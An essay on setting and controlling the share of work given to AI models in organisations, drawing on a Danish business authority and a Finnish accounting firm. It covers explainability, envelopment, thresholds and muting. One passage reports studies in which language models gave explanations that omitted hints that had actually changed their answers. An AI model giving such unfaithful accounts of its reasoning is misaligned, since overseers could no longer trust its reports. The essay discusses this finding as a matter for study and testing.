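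That power seems to come mostly from how the authority got its models. It employed its own data scientists, built small systems and started from case workers' requests. A firm that wrote its own accounting software in the same way could give its clerks just as much say. If the authority had bought a sealed fraud model from a vendor, its case workers would have had less say, even if the model were of the same kind.

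### Can a model be a party to a negotiation?

To negotiate, a party has to want something and be able to hold out for it. The fraud model has no stake in whether its threshold is 0.80 or 0.90, and it cannot refuse to be muted. On this view, only people negotiate, and they take the model's limits into account as a builder and a client bargaining over a design take into account how much weight a beam will hold. This fits an established approach to technology at work. *What's Under Construction Here* (Leonardi and Barley, 2010) reports that scholars who take this approach generally trace organisational change to social action among people.

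An organisation also cannot hold a model accountable for results. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that accountability only works on someone who responds to penalties. Officials care about promotion, income and staying out of jail, so an organisation can hold them to their duties, but a model has nothing comparable to lose. The same difficulty affects theories that treat delegation to AI like delegation to an employee. Guggenberger and colleagues use principal-agent theory, which assumes that both parties pursue their own interests and recommends rewards to align those interests. An office can test a fraud model before using it and monitor it afterwards, but it can't motivate the model with rewards.

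The relational reply to this objection is that agency belongs to the whole arrangement of people and objects, and no part of it needs to want anything. According to the sociologist Bruno Latour, people hand work over to objects all the time. A speed bump does some of a traffic officer's job, and what happens on the road then depends on drivers, bump and council together. *Artifacts that Organize* (2012) applies Latour's concept of delegation to two cases from the Open Science Grid, a computing network, and concludes that delegation to technology redistributes responsibility for organisational decisions and changes which work is visible. *Negotiating Agency and Control*, by Gibbs, Kirkwood and colleagues, takes a related approach. It starts from Anthony Giddens's theory of structuration, the process by which people's actions and the structures around them produce each other, and treats intelligent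 technology as an agent in that process.

The relational view is right that a model changes the negotiation as well as supplying facts for it. Once a fraud score exists, a case worker who wants to leave a high-scoring company alone may have to justify that to colleagues, which nobody had to do before.

But this view does not distinguish AI from other technology. *Delegating Agency in the Public Sector* (Grøder and Parmiggiani, 2023) used Latour's concept to trace how staff and technology shared the assessment of sick-leave cases at a Scandinavian welfare agency, where AI was still only a plan. If the existing technology was already an agent there, then so is an ERP system, and being an agent in this sense cannot be what makes AI a more equal partner. The word "negotiation" is best kept for what happens among people.

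In recent work, Schmitz and Bryson call AI systems "ordinary" agents, meaning active entities without moral status that morally responsible people can use. On this view, an AI system is an agent but cannot take the blame. When nobody is responsible for a decision, they blame the design of the institution and its technology, since both could have been set up differently. They set three conditions for using AI in a public body: it must keep clear and just lines of human accountability, the people whose work the system supports must be able to verify that it functions correctly, and the system must not weaken the body's ability to carry out the law legitimately and provide long-term stability. The signature check meets the second condition far more easily than the fraud model does.

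Liu draws a similar distinction for groups of AI agents that plan, solve and review work among themselves. Like human organisations, these groups divide up work and coordinate it, but they rely on prompts, stored records and permissions where people would rely on trust, motivation and accountability. In Liu's simulation of 8,000 tasks, and in runs with real language models, arrangements that copied human teams often did worse than ones built around shared records. Adding a "reviewer" does not provide a second opinion if it makes the same errors as the program it reviews. The simulated tasks were synthetic, and Liu presents the results as evidence about mechanisms, not as an estimate for AI agents in general.

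A human colleague also brings their own moral outlook, which neither a fraud score nor a reviewing program supplies. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that public bodies benefit from employing officials with different moral outlooks, because they correct one another and some will question an instruction. Ten case workers who each choose which companies to investigate will disagree about some of them, and those disagreements can reveal that a rule is unfair. The disagreements may never arise if all ten work from the same list.

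## How do the available models shape the level?

The model that produces a list of suspicious companies strongly affects whether ten case workers can all safely work from it. A lab usually has several candidate models for a task. The most accurate one should not always do the largest share of the work, because the office also has to find and correct the model's mistakes.

### Properties that move the level

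Only a model's accuracy on the organisation's own cases matters. A model that reads signatures well on clean scans may do badly on photographs that founders took at home. Published rankings don't help much either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods of sorting cases into two classes on 79 real datasets and found no stable order among them. Features of a dataset such as its size or balance did not reliably predict which method would do best. A lab that wants to separate fraudulent companies from honest ones therefore has to try several models on its own records.

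A more accurate model lets an office check fewer outputs, provided the office knows which errors have become rarer. If 2% of new companies are fraudulent, a model that clears every company is 98% accurate but catches no fraud.

When an office wants people to check only the doubtful cases, reliable confidence scores can matter more than accuracy. Suppose two signature models each make 40 mistakes in 1,000 documents. 36 of the first model's mistakes are among the 100 documents with the lowest scores, so case workers who check those 100 miss only four mistakes. The second model's mistakes are equally common at every score, so checking its lowest 100 catches only about four and misses about 36. The office could let the first model handle 90% of the documents alone, but it would have to check far more of the second model's work to catch as many mistakes.

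Even good scores are a poor guide to how a model will handle input unlike anything in its training data. Asatiani and colleagues report that an outside tester gave the Danish authority's Signature model a picture of a wooden toy animal, and the model classified it as a signed document.

A model that works on poor input can handle more cases. If it fails on dark or crooked photographs, staff have to handle those cases unless the lab can improve the photographs first. For example, PassportEye read identity documents more reliably when the lab rotated the photographs, which presumably left fewer for staff to read.

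According to Asatiani and colleagues, neural networks often cope better with noisy input, while decision trees can be quicker to retrain. Quick retraining helps most when the cases keep changing, as they do with fraud. While a model is out of date, case workers have to examine more companies themselves. Even quick retraining requires new examples labelled with the right answers, and someone has to investigate companies to get them.

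Explainability affects the level too, but many people believe that an organisation can have it only by giving up accuracy.

### The supposed trade-off

A short decision tree is easy to explain because the path through its questions is the reason for the result. It might check whether a company has an auditor, then whether more than 50 other firms share its address. A neural network can pick up subtler patterns but has no such path. Asatiani and colleagues present this as a trade-off in which more flexible models are more accurate but harder to explain. An organisation that insisted on explanations would then have to accept more mistakes, so it would probably give the model less to do.

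The Danish lab did not assume that the trade-off between explainability and performance always holds. Steven, one of its data scientists, said that when explainable models give very bad output and more advanced ones do better, the lab uses the advanced ones and then works out how to explain the results. Asatiani and colleagues report in their companion article that choosing a more transparent model reduced performance only negligibly in most projects, but they give no figures.

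In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known objection to the idea that organisations must trade accuracy for interpretability. She argues that they should use interpretable models, which people can understand directly, instead of explaining a black box afterwards. Simple models, she writes, often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared features.

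One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team more, because it exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

Her other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors, yet a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. This is good evidence against buying COMPAS but weaker evidence against the trade-off. As Rudin notes, COMPAS did not come from machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret the tool if the company published how it works.

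*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and others, makes a more general, theoretical argument. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and the paper calls these models the Rashomon set. The set contains every model whose training loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) exceeds the lowest by no more than the organisation will tolerate. If the loss is the error rate, the best model gets 8% of cases wrong and the organisation will tolerate one percentage point more, the set contains every model with an error rate of up to 9%. Under weak assumptions, a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model. A later paper by Rudin and others, *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), concludes that there is often no excuse for still using black boxes.

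That conclusion is too strong for an office that doesn't know how large the set is for its own data. A simple model may also exist that the lab can't find. Rudin accepts that the search can be computationally hard and takes knowledge of the field, and that many organisations have no analysts trained for it.

She does describe a way to make the price of simplicity explicit. The lab searches for the model that minimises

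share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model,

where size could be the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, each extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. Data scientists and case workers could settle the value of λ together, since it expresses how many mistakes they would accept for a model that staff can read.

When a Rashomon set is large, an authority's choice between equally accurate models can also affect which companies it investigates. Two models that are each wrong about 9% of companies may be wrong about different ones.

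Asatiani and colleagues accept much of Rudin's case. They recommend "gray-box" models, whose structure follows laws or principles already known in the field. They also warn that an organisation should not adopt a black box until it has made a significant effort to find an interpretable model, even if it uses envelopment to limit the black box's inputs or actions. This warning is hard to reconcile with the rest of their article, which presents envelopment as a way to widen the choice of models. They do not report whether the lab looked for an interpretable model for signatures. The omission is easier to excuse because signatures are images, and Rudin grants that deep learning brings major gains with images, though she thinks labs can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.

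### Do complex models still win on tables?

Most of the authority's fraud and bankruptcy data is tabular, meaning it comes in rows and columns. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 tabular datasets selected by hand from 1,053. Gradient-boosted trees still performed well, but the best neural networks equalled or beat them after tuning. Foundation models, which developers train in advance for use on many different tables, did best on small datasets. Each type of model generally did best when many tuned versions of it were combined. Such a combination is harder to explain than a single version, so the top-ranked models are unlikely to be ones that case workers can read.

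The margin may be small, however. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network designed to be interpretable and compares it with other models on seven datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. XGBoost, the widely used gradient-boosting program behind the Danish fraud model, scored highest on six. The best interpretable model came within about 0.02 of the top score on every dataset but one, where the gap was 0.06. The researchers were testing their own design, so some caution is warranted. Traditional simple models sometimes did much worse. On one dataset XGBoost scored 0.64, a decision tree 0.45 and logistic regression 0.22. That result conflicts with Rudin's claim about logistic regression, unless careful preparation of the data would have closed the gap.

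Other recent work is more favourable to her view. Billa and colleagues report that Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, found strong evidence against the trade-off. That comparison focused on generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input, so a person can inspect each contribution on its own.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes the last step of a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the answers in its training examples. The modified model performed on par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A case worker could use such a model to see which past companies counted most towards a fraud score. But the earlier steps are still opaque, so the case worker would not learn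 why the model treats those companies as similar to the one being scored.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two further studies. In one, which covered 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, opaque combinations of models were more accurate, but the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model was limited. The other, on public policy, found no direct trade-off, and its interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. An organisation could therefore give up a little accuracy for an interpretable model and still have staff who don't understand it.

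On this evidence, complex models still tend to perform better on tabular data, but often by so little that an organisation should measure the difference before it accepts a black box. Rudin has proposed requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were. For fraud, the lab would need to compare the models on recent cases. TabArena leaves out data whose patterns shift over time, and a model that performs better on a stable dataset may lose its advantage once fraudsters change their methods.

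### How easily can a person check the output?

Mark, another of the lab's data scientists, said that an algorithm needs to be more explainable when a case worker finds it harder to see the right answer. By this rule, how much explanation the office needs depends on the task, and it needs less when a case worker can check an output quickly.

Besides how long a check takes, an office needs to know the consequences of a mistake and whether anyone ever learns the right answer. Without the right answers, it can't measure how often the model is wrong. The Danish articles measure none of these things, so the comparison below is an estimate based on what four of the authority's models do.

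| Task | Time to check one output | Does anyone learn the truth? | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Seconds | Yes, as soon as someone looks at the document | A delay for the founders, or an unsigned document on file |
| Sector code | Probably minutes, to compare a description of the business with the list of codes | Usually, but some companies fit several codes | Usually small for one company, larger if the errors distort statistics |
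| Fraud at registration | Hours or weeks, for an investigation | Only for some companies | High, both for an honest company under suspicion and for the victims of a missed fraud |
| Bankruptcy | Impossible on the day of the prediction | Usually, after months or years | An unnecessary offer of advice, or a failing company that gets none |

Sector codes are a similar case to signatures, and the lab used a neural network for both. A case worker can read what the company does and decide whether the suggested code fits. About 25% of the existing codes were wrong in 2020, so even a mediocre model might improve the register. But if the lab trained the model on the uncorrected codes, the model would learn some of the old mistakes.

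A consultant can't check a bankruptcy prediction by examining the company more closely, but the lab can compare last year's predictions with what happened. It can then know that the model is right about, say, 70% of the companies it marks as likely to fail, without knowing which of this year's predictions are right. That is often accurate enough for deciding which companies to offer advice, because the offer does little harm to a healthy company, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty. Advice that works also makes the model's accuracy harder to measure, because a company that recovers with a consultant's help looks like a false alarm.

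Fraud is the hardest of the four. Suppose 1,000 companies register, the model flags 50, and case workers find that 20 of those are fraudulent. The office then knows that 40% of the warnings were right, but it doesn't know how many of the other 950 companies are fraudulent. To find out, it could investigate 50 of them at random. If it found one fraud, the best estimate would be 19 frauds among the 950, which would mean the model had caught about half of the total. That estimate would be very uncertain because it rests on a single case, and the office would have spent as much effort on the sample as on the warnings. But without such a sample, a model that misses most of the fraud can look successful for years.

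### Why the argument for signatures doesn't carry over to fraud

Steven explained the choice of a neural network for signatures with an imaginary phone call. A founder asks why the authority rejected a document, and the case worker answers that it has no signature. When the founder asks how the case worker knows, the case worker can reply, "I have looked at the document," without mentioning the network.

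*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) helps show why this works by distinguishing the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The founder needs an answer to the second kind of question, about the document, and the case worker can give one without understanding the model. The network only flagged the document for the case worker. This reasoning doesn't cover documents that pass without anyone looking at them.

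Jason, a team leader, said the lab uses neural networks only where the impact is low or there is "an otherwise objective relation to falseness". Detecting fraud at registration meets neither condition, because suspicion can seriously damage a new business and no field on a form shows whether the founders intend to cheat.

One could object that the case worker investigates every suspected company anyway. By the end, the case worker should have reasons for the decision that do not depend on the model, just as with a signature. Jason made a similar point about the law when he said that the authority only has to present the human's decision in court. If that is right, a black box that finds more fraud might be acceptable here too.

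The objection is sound for the final decision but doesn't cover what happens earlier. An investigation takes a long time, so the case worker needs to know where to begin. The company may also want to know why the authority singled it out, which a later finding doesn't explain. Rudin adds that people find it hard to combine a black box's output with information from outside the database. Suppose a case worker knows that a crowded address belongs to a respectable accountant. The case worker can discount the warning if the address produced most of the fraud score, but has to guess if nobody can tell what produced it.

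It is less clear whether the lab's fraud model solves these problems. The companion article calls the model explainable. But in the 2021 article, the same researchers write that gradient boosting makes a decision tree's behaviour much harder to explain, and Martens and colleagues class XGBoost as a black box. These descriptions seem to rest on different standards. Mark wanted algorithms that give some sense of which factors matter most, and gradient boosting can provide that. By Rudin's standard, a list of important factors would not make the model interpretable.

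Such a list can also be wrong. Martens and colleagues give examples from credit scoring in which an explanation cites stable employment although the model does not use it, or a common method names different "important" factors when run twice on the same case. This matters more for fraud scores than for missing signatures, because a case worker can see whether a form is signed even if the explanation is wrong, but may spend a week on the wrong lead after getting a false reason for a fraud score.

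### When no model fits

When no candidate model is good enough, the Danish lab and its case workers can break the problem up differently or change the case workers' role.

Breaking up a problem lets an office set a different level of agency for each part. For example, no model is likely to determine reliably whether an annual statement is correct, but ordinary rules can check whether assets equal liabilities and block the filing if they don't. A model can estimate whether the auditor's text describes improper valuations, and a case worker can judge the doubtful cases. The authority has tools for each of these jobs, although the articles do not say that it arrived at them by breaking up this problem.

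In their companion article, Asatiani and colleagues recommend such modules because narrow applications are easier to control and explain. But every part of a statement can look acceptable while the combination is suspicious, as when a company with almost no staff reports large sales. Someone has to remain responsible for the whole statement, because modules that each handle one part will miss this kind of problem.

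Suppose Daniel's team, which wanted help with unfamiliar kinds of fraud, could only get a model that finds companies resembling past cases. The team might then change the case workers' role, giving the model much of the search for familiar schemes so that the case workers have more time to look for new ones without the model.

This could be a good arrangement, but the office would have fitted people's jobs around a limitation of the software. If the case workers instead spent the day confirming the model's matches, they would have less time for the fraud they were most worried about. Any redesign is therefore worth comparing with leaving the task to staff. Asatiani and colleagues do not list leaving it to staff as a response, perhaps because they studied a lab whose job was to build models.

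### Language models as candidates

A general-purpose language model can attempt all four tasks without any training on the organisation's own cases. An office can write instructions in the morning and have a prototype by the afternoon. This makes it more likely that at least one candidate fits, but the lab still needs cases with known answers to find out how often the model is right.

A usable confidence figure is harder to get from a language model, because the model's statement of how sure it is is itself generated text. Before the lab uses "90% sure" as a threshold, it has to test whether answers with that label are right about 90% of the time. Changing the model's behaviour is easier, because rewriting an instruction takes minutes. But the new wording may cause errors on questions the model used to answer correctly, so the lab should run its tests again after each change.

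A language model's output can also take much longer to check than a narrow classifier's. A case worker can verify a missing signature at a glance, but a one-page summary of a 60-page annual statement might leave out the note that matters most. The only sure way to find the omission is to read the statement, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. An office that replaces a classifier with a language model may therefore need more human checking even if accuracy stays the same.

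Unlike the lab's neural networks, language models can give a reason in plain language for every answer, but that reason may have little to do with what produced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then favoured A on new questions and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern.

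Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may not hold for the models an organisation would use in late 2026.

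An organisation can run a similar test on its own model by taking a company that the model calls suspicious, changing only the address and asking again. If the verdict changes but the first explanation mentioned only the accounts, that explanation left out the effect of the address.

A stated reason can still be useful as a claim about the company. If the stated reason is that a director ran three firms that went bankrupt, a case worker can check this in the register, and the fact counts as evidence whether or not it influenced the model. The office can also require the model to quote the passages it relies on, and an ordinary program can confirm that the quotations appear in the documents. These checks catch invented facts but do not reveal what the model overlooked, so a case worker who reads only the quoted passages could still miss the sentence that clears the company.

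## Which controls hold a system at the agreed level, and how is the level changed later?

Once an organisation has agreed how much a model may do, it has to keep to that agreement as real cases arrive. Founders send photographs that nobody planned for, fraudsters change their methods, and a busy office may start to skip checks. Asatiani and colleagues call the Danish authority's precautions envelopment, which means limiting a system's surroundings, data, outputs or purposes so that it deals only with what it can handle. Case workers also have controls for changing a model's share of the work after launch.

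### From robot arms to office software

Envelopment began with factory robots. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, defines a robot's work envelope as the volume swept by all its programmable movements. A factory can mark this area on the floor and keep people out while the robot is running, so the robot doesn't need to recognise them.

In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) widened the idea, arguing that simple machines often succeed because people have adapted the surroundings to them, not because they have become intelligent. A dishwasher's envelope, for example, is the closed box it comes with. In *AI and the path to envelopment*, Robbins (2019) imagines a humanoid robot washing dishes at a sink instead, where it might scrub a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate.

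Floridi used envelopment to explain when machines succeed, whereas Robbins uses it to decide when they are acceptable. Robbins argues that people can accept a machine with opaque reasoning if they know enough about its training data, boundaries, inputs, outputs and function to limit it properly. He considers it unethical to deploy a machine if a suitable envelope is too hard to build, as he thinks it is for driverless cars.

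The reasoning behind envelopes goes back to the law of requisite variety, under which a system needs at least as much variety as the surroundings it has to handle. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, related the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a control system with more actions available can compensate for a larger variety of disturbances. In the simplest case, every kind of disturbance needs its own response, so a system with three responses can deal with at most three kinds. If a fourth kind turns up, the organisation can either add a response or use an envelope to keep that kind of disturbance away from the system.

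### The five kinds of envelope

Asatiani and colleagues turned Robbins's list of things to know into five methods of control. They applied this theory only after two rounds of interview analysis suggested that it fitted. The authority's staff had not been following it.

| Kind | What the organisation limits | An example from Robbins | The Danish instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The situations the system meets | A robot vacuum cleaner that stays on one floor of a home | A filter that keeps pictures of other things away from the Signature model |
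| Training data | The examples the model learns from | A skin-cancer model that learned mostly from fair-skinned patients, so users should test it before relying on it for darker skin | Staff select the examples, and models learn only when the lab retrains them |
| Input | The data that reaches the model, and its quality | A model that accepts only an image of a mole | The lab rotates photographs of identity documents so that PassportEye can read them |
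| Output | What the system can produce or do | AlphaGo, which can only make legal moves in the board game Go | The Signature model gives probabilities, and a case worker makes any rejection |
| Function | The purposes the system serves | A program that listens to emergency calls only for signs of cardiac arrest | None observed |

The Signature model's mistake with the wooden toy animal led to the clearest Danish example of a boundary. The right answer, that the picture didn't show a document, was not among the model's three possible answers, and the enormous number of internal states in its neural network couldn't make up for that. The model was trained on scans and photographs of black-and-white documents, so its answer to anything else was unpredictable.

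The authority put a filter in front of the model to remove images that are not photographs of a paper document, so every document now goes through a screening step before the check for completeness. The lab could instead have added "not a document" as a fourth answer and trained the model on toys, pets and holiday photographs.

The filter solves only part of the problem. It presumably lets through a signed tenancy agreement, which is a paper document but doesn't found a company. It also has to tell documents apart from other pictures, and Asatiani and colleagues do not report how often it gets this wrong. An outside evaluator found the gap by trying a picture that no founder was likely to send, so an office that tests its models only on typical documents could easily miss a similar gap.

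A narrow output can sometimes make a wide range of inputs harmless. Robbins points out that AlphaGo could receive live security-camera footage from all over the world and still only make legal moves in Go. The Signature model's output is just as narrow, but its effect depends on the office's procedure. A wrong "signed" result does little harm if a case worker opens every document anyway, but it can put an unsigned document on the register if the result lets the document through. The same output limit therefore gives less protection when the model has more agency.

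### Why the authority refused continuous learning

The authority rejected models that keep learning from incoming cases because it wanted full control over what its models learn. Asatiani and colleagues explain that unchecked data could introduce bias or cause overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns that do not hold for new cases.

Continuous learning would also make an agreed level of agency hard to maintain, although they do not make this point. Suppose case workers agree in March to investigate every company that scores above 0.80 for fraud. If the model then learns from each new registration, a score of 0.80 may indicate a different risk of fraud by June. The model's share of the work could grow or shrink without anyone deciding to change it, and the test results from March would describe an earlier version of the model.

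Keeping the same model doesn't hold the level completely steady, because the incoming cases can still change. If more founders start sending dark phone photos, the number of doubtful documents might rise from 50 a month to 120 with the same model and threshold. But staff can at least rule out a change in the model as the cause.

This control requires the authority's data scientists and case workers to talk regularly about how the models are performing and what new kinds of data are arriving, and then to retrain the models together. Asatiani and colleagues call the process time-consuming.

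### The missing function envelope

Function envelopment means deciding not to use a system for certain purposes, even if it would be accurate for them. For example, the Bankruptcy model finds companies that need help, and the authority could forbid anyone from using it to choose companies for inspection. Asatiani and colleagues did not observe discussions about such limits. They believe this is because government regulations had already specified each system's goals narrowly.

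This is plausible for a public authority, but one of their interviews suggests that the question did come up. James, who led the lab at the time, said the lab was using more data connected to people's incomes, which are secret in Denmark. He added that one model needed more governance to keep the lab from going "outside our initial intentions". Asatiani and colleagues discuss this remark under training and input data, but it sounds at least as much like a concern about function. A private firm with no comparable regulations would have to set such limits itself.

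### Controls that case workers can use

The lab builds most of the envelope around a model. Case workers can also control a model by adjusting thresholds, acting on flags, overruling results and muting it. Asatiani and colleagues class thresholds and flags as boundary envelopment, but the term fits only loosely because these two controls affect what happens to a model's output, not the inputs it receives.

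Case workers can move the threshold on some models, and the effect on the level of agency depends on what the score measures. A higher threshold for "signed" gives them more documents to check. But if the office raises the threshold for fraud from 0.80 to 0.90, fewer companies reach the case workers' list. The model then effectively clears more companies by itself, even though the higher number may sound stricter. (How to calculate a good threshold is a separate problem.)

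Case workers may also have more reason to raise a fraud threshold than to lower it. They notice a false alarm because it leads to a needless investigation, but a missed fraud may never come to light. Maintenance staff in a factory get better feedback. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a German car manufacturer's chassis plant that was introducing software to predict equipment faults, which issued a warning when sensor readings crossed certain thresholds. At first it gave many false warnings, and each one required an inspection on site, so operators began to pool the warnings and decide which were urgent. Operators and specialists considered changing the thresholds both after a false warning and after a breakdown that had come without a warning.

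The plant's management discussed letting only selected "key users" make such changes, because decisions made by lower-level staff could become hard to trace. The same risk exists in an office, where if ten case workers each set their own fraud threshold, whether the authority investigates a company depends partly on who is on duty. A shared threshold avoids this but takes longer to change. The Danish evaluation form, which records each change, is a reasonable compromise if staff fill it in. Herrmann's account of the plant is based on company documents and four interviews, so it is better evidence of which options people considered than of which one works.

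A flag turns a probability into a simple mark, which is easy to act on but hides the difference between a company that scores 0.81 and one that scores 0.99 unless the case worker can also see the score. Overruling a flag changes the result in one case but leaves the model as it was, so without a record the next case worker will get the same bad warnings. If staff record their overrulings, the lab can find patterns, such as case workers rejecting most of the model's warnings about restaurants.

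Jason, a team leader at the lab, said that being able to mute a model or change its threshold was "a major cultural factor" in getting staff to adopt the technology. This is plausible because people may be more willing to try a system they can switch off. But it is a team leader's view of why case workers accepted the models, and the study gives no figures for how often they used either control.

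### What happens when staff mute a model

Asatiani and colleagues treat the muted model, which the lab took down for retraining, as a case of renegotiated agency. The example comes from an interview with James, who did not name the model.

When a model is muted, staff have to do its share of the task. How hard this is depends on the previous arrangement. Case workers who were already opening every document lose only a flag, but if the model had been passing 900 of every 1,000 documents by itself, they have 900 more to check. An office that has cut its staff to match the model's share may be unable to mute the model even when everyone agrees it is bad.

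Before the model is switched back on, the case workers and the lab have to negotiate a new level of agency for it. The retrained version may be better at finding fraud but give every company a higher score, in which case the old threshold of 0.80 would make the list far too long. Case workers also have to decide whether to trust it with the same share of the work as before. A cautious office could run it for a month without acting on its output, compare its results with the case workers' own decisions, and only then agree on a threshold. James's account stops at the retraining, so it is unclear whether this model ever returned to use or what share of the work it got.

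Changes like these carry risks of their own. Older OSHA guidance cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during programming, repair or adjustment, when a worker may be within the robot's reach, rather than during normal operation. The comparison with office software is loose, but retraining also suspends some of the usual protections, because staff have no experience with the new version and the old test results no longer apply to it.

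Muting also has the drawback of blocking a model's good output along with the bad. Herrmann describes a more limited approach, "intervening use", in which people occasionally interrupt an automated process to take control or change its settings for a selected period. For example, an office could have staff check every registration for two weeks after a change in the law, then return to the normal threshold.

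### Two years in a Finnish accounting firm

*Transition to Human-AI Work* (Ruissalo, 2024) follows a large Finnish accounting firm as it introduces a system for processing purchase invoices. The system predicts each invoice's posting, which consists of the account the cost belongs to and the correct value-added tax (VAT) entry. Between January 2020 and December 2021, Ruissalo held 66 interviews, 39 of them with accountants and specialists who tested or used the system.

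The firm combined two of the controls described above. The accounting software lists predictions below a set confidence threshold, and an accountant confirms or corrects each one. Accountants can also switch the system on or off for a whole client, or for a single supplier to that client, which is a more precise form of muting. For example, an accountant could leave the system on for a client's electricity bills, which look the same every month, and switch it off for a builder whose invoices mix repairs with new construction.

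Accountants' work changed in three phases. Before the launch, they entered most postings by hand and checked each one against the invoice. The firm's AI unit chose to automate this task and asked accountants how they did it, and a small group of accountants tested a pilot. But the data scientists mainly learned the official procedure and had little sense of how accountants handled invoices in practice.

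In September 2020 the firm began using the system for a limited group of about 100 client companies. Wrong postings were common, and the system marked some of them as guaranteed to be correct. A confidence threshold cannot catch such mistakes, because it sends only low-scoring postings to an accountant. Accountants responded by checking every posting that had the slightest chance of being wrong, so during these months the system's effective level of agency was much lower than its formal level. The extra checking was tedious, but it made accountants better at explaining why they treated certain invoices as they did, which helped the data scientists find the faults.

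In February 2021 the lead data scientist fixed the last critical fault, which was in the VAT predictions, and the system went into full use in March. Since then, accountants have checked the uncertain postings individually and seen the others only in a report at the end of the process. The report shows the final values but not the invoice details, so accountants check the original invoice only if a value looks unusual. They also supervise the system and can switch it off for a client if it performs badly. Their corrections become training data.

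The accountants' job had gone from entering postings to finding the system's faults and then to supervising it, but they told Ruissalo that they saw themselves as doing the same work, only faster. Ruissalo doubts that such a system frees people with narrowly defined jobs for more interesting tasks, and thinks it may simply make their work more intense.

The final phase also shows how the controls can weaken while the software stays the same. Some accountants wondered whether they had begun to take the system's postings for granted. Newer recruits in particular did not recognise it as a separate system, so the option to turn it off was of little use to them. The AI unit had moved on to maintenance, and its regular exchanges with the accountants had ended. Accountants could still turn the system off, but they had lost their main opportunity to discuss what else should change. Ruissalo recommends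 that managers set and enforce formal routines for checking, because informal habits tend to favour speed.

Ruissalo relied mainly on interviews at one firm and does not report error rates before and after the launch. The study therefore gives good evidence of how the work changed, but Ruissalo inferred the risk of skill loss and did not measure it.

### The limits of an envelope

An envelope can go out of date while every part of it still works as designed. Suppose a new kind of digital signature comes into use. The filter lets through a document signed this way because it is still a document, but the Signature model was not trained on such signatures and may classify the signature as missing. Asatiani and colleagues warn that a boundary becomes outdated in this way unless staff keep monitoring the model and its training data.

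Herrmann's second case suggests a partial remedy. A pump manufacturer uses fixed thresholds to detect known faults and a separate model to detect readings that are unusual in any way. Technicians and data analysts interpret the results together, and weekly meetings help improve the tool. An office could similarly check for documents that differ from the training examples, but staff would then have one more system to maintain.

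Maintaining an envelope can use up much of the time that a model saves. If a model saves 30 hours a month, but labelling examples, testing odd inputs and attending evaluation meetings take 20, the net saving is 10 hours. The people doing this work also need to know the task well enough to recognise a wrong answer. A firm that replaces its experienced case workers with the model loses the people who could tell when the envelope needs to change.

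Some of the burden can fall on people outside the organisation. Floridi warned that technology may force people to adjust to it because that is the best or only way to make things work. For example, an authority could make its signature check more reliable by accepting only flat, well-lit scans, but founders without a scanner would then have to find one. Robbins accepts that an envelope can be unethical, and says this is a reason to find out what envelope a machine needs before introducing it.

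The most serious danger is that careful limits make a poor model look acceptable. Asatiani and colleagues write that envelopment lets an organisation trade some explainability for accuracy "without needing to worry", as long as the model stays within limits of predictable behaviour. But a predictable model can still perform badly, and Robbins says an enveloped machine may be "spectacularly bad" at its job. He adds that people who have a precise description of the machine's function and limits at least know what to test, but someone still has to test it.

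Robbins's example of emergency calls shows how the danger can arise. He argues that if the program fails to detect a cardiac arrest, the caller is no worse off than without it, because the operator is still handling the call. This holds only if the operator listens as carefully as before and the program adds to the human check instead of replacing it. If the Signature model wrongly reports a signature and nobody looks at the document again, the result is worse than without the model, because a case worker used to look. Random checks would show how often this happens. They are expensive for fraud, but here a case worker needs only seconds for each document.

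## Can the right level be calculated?

Case workers who can move a threshold still have to decide where to set it. If a task consists of many similar cases, an office can calculate a good threshold from the cost of a review and the costs of the two possible mistakes. The method goes back to 1970, when Chow worked out which cases an automatic recognition system should leave undecided.

### When is a review worth its cost?

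Let p be the probability that a founding document has no signature. Assume for now that the model's scores are calibrated, which means that 10% of the documents with a score of 0.10 really are unsigned. Let A be the cost of accepting an unsigned document, R the cost of rejecting a signed one, and c the cost of a review by a case worker who never makes a mistake. Each document then has three possible treatments, with these expected costs:

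- accepting it automatically costs p × A
- rejecting it automatically costs (1 − p) × R
- sending it to a case worker costs c

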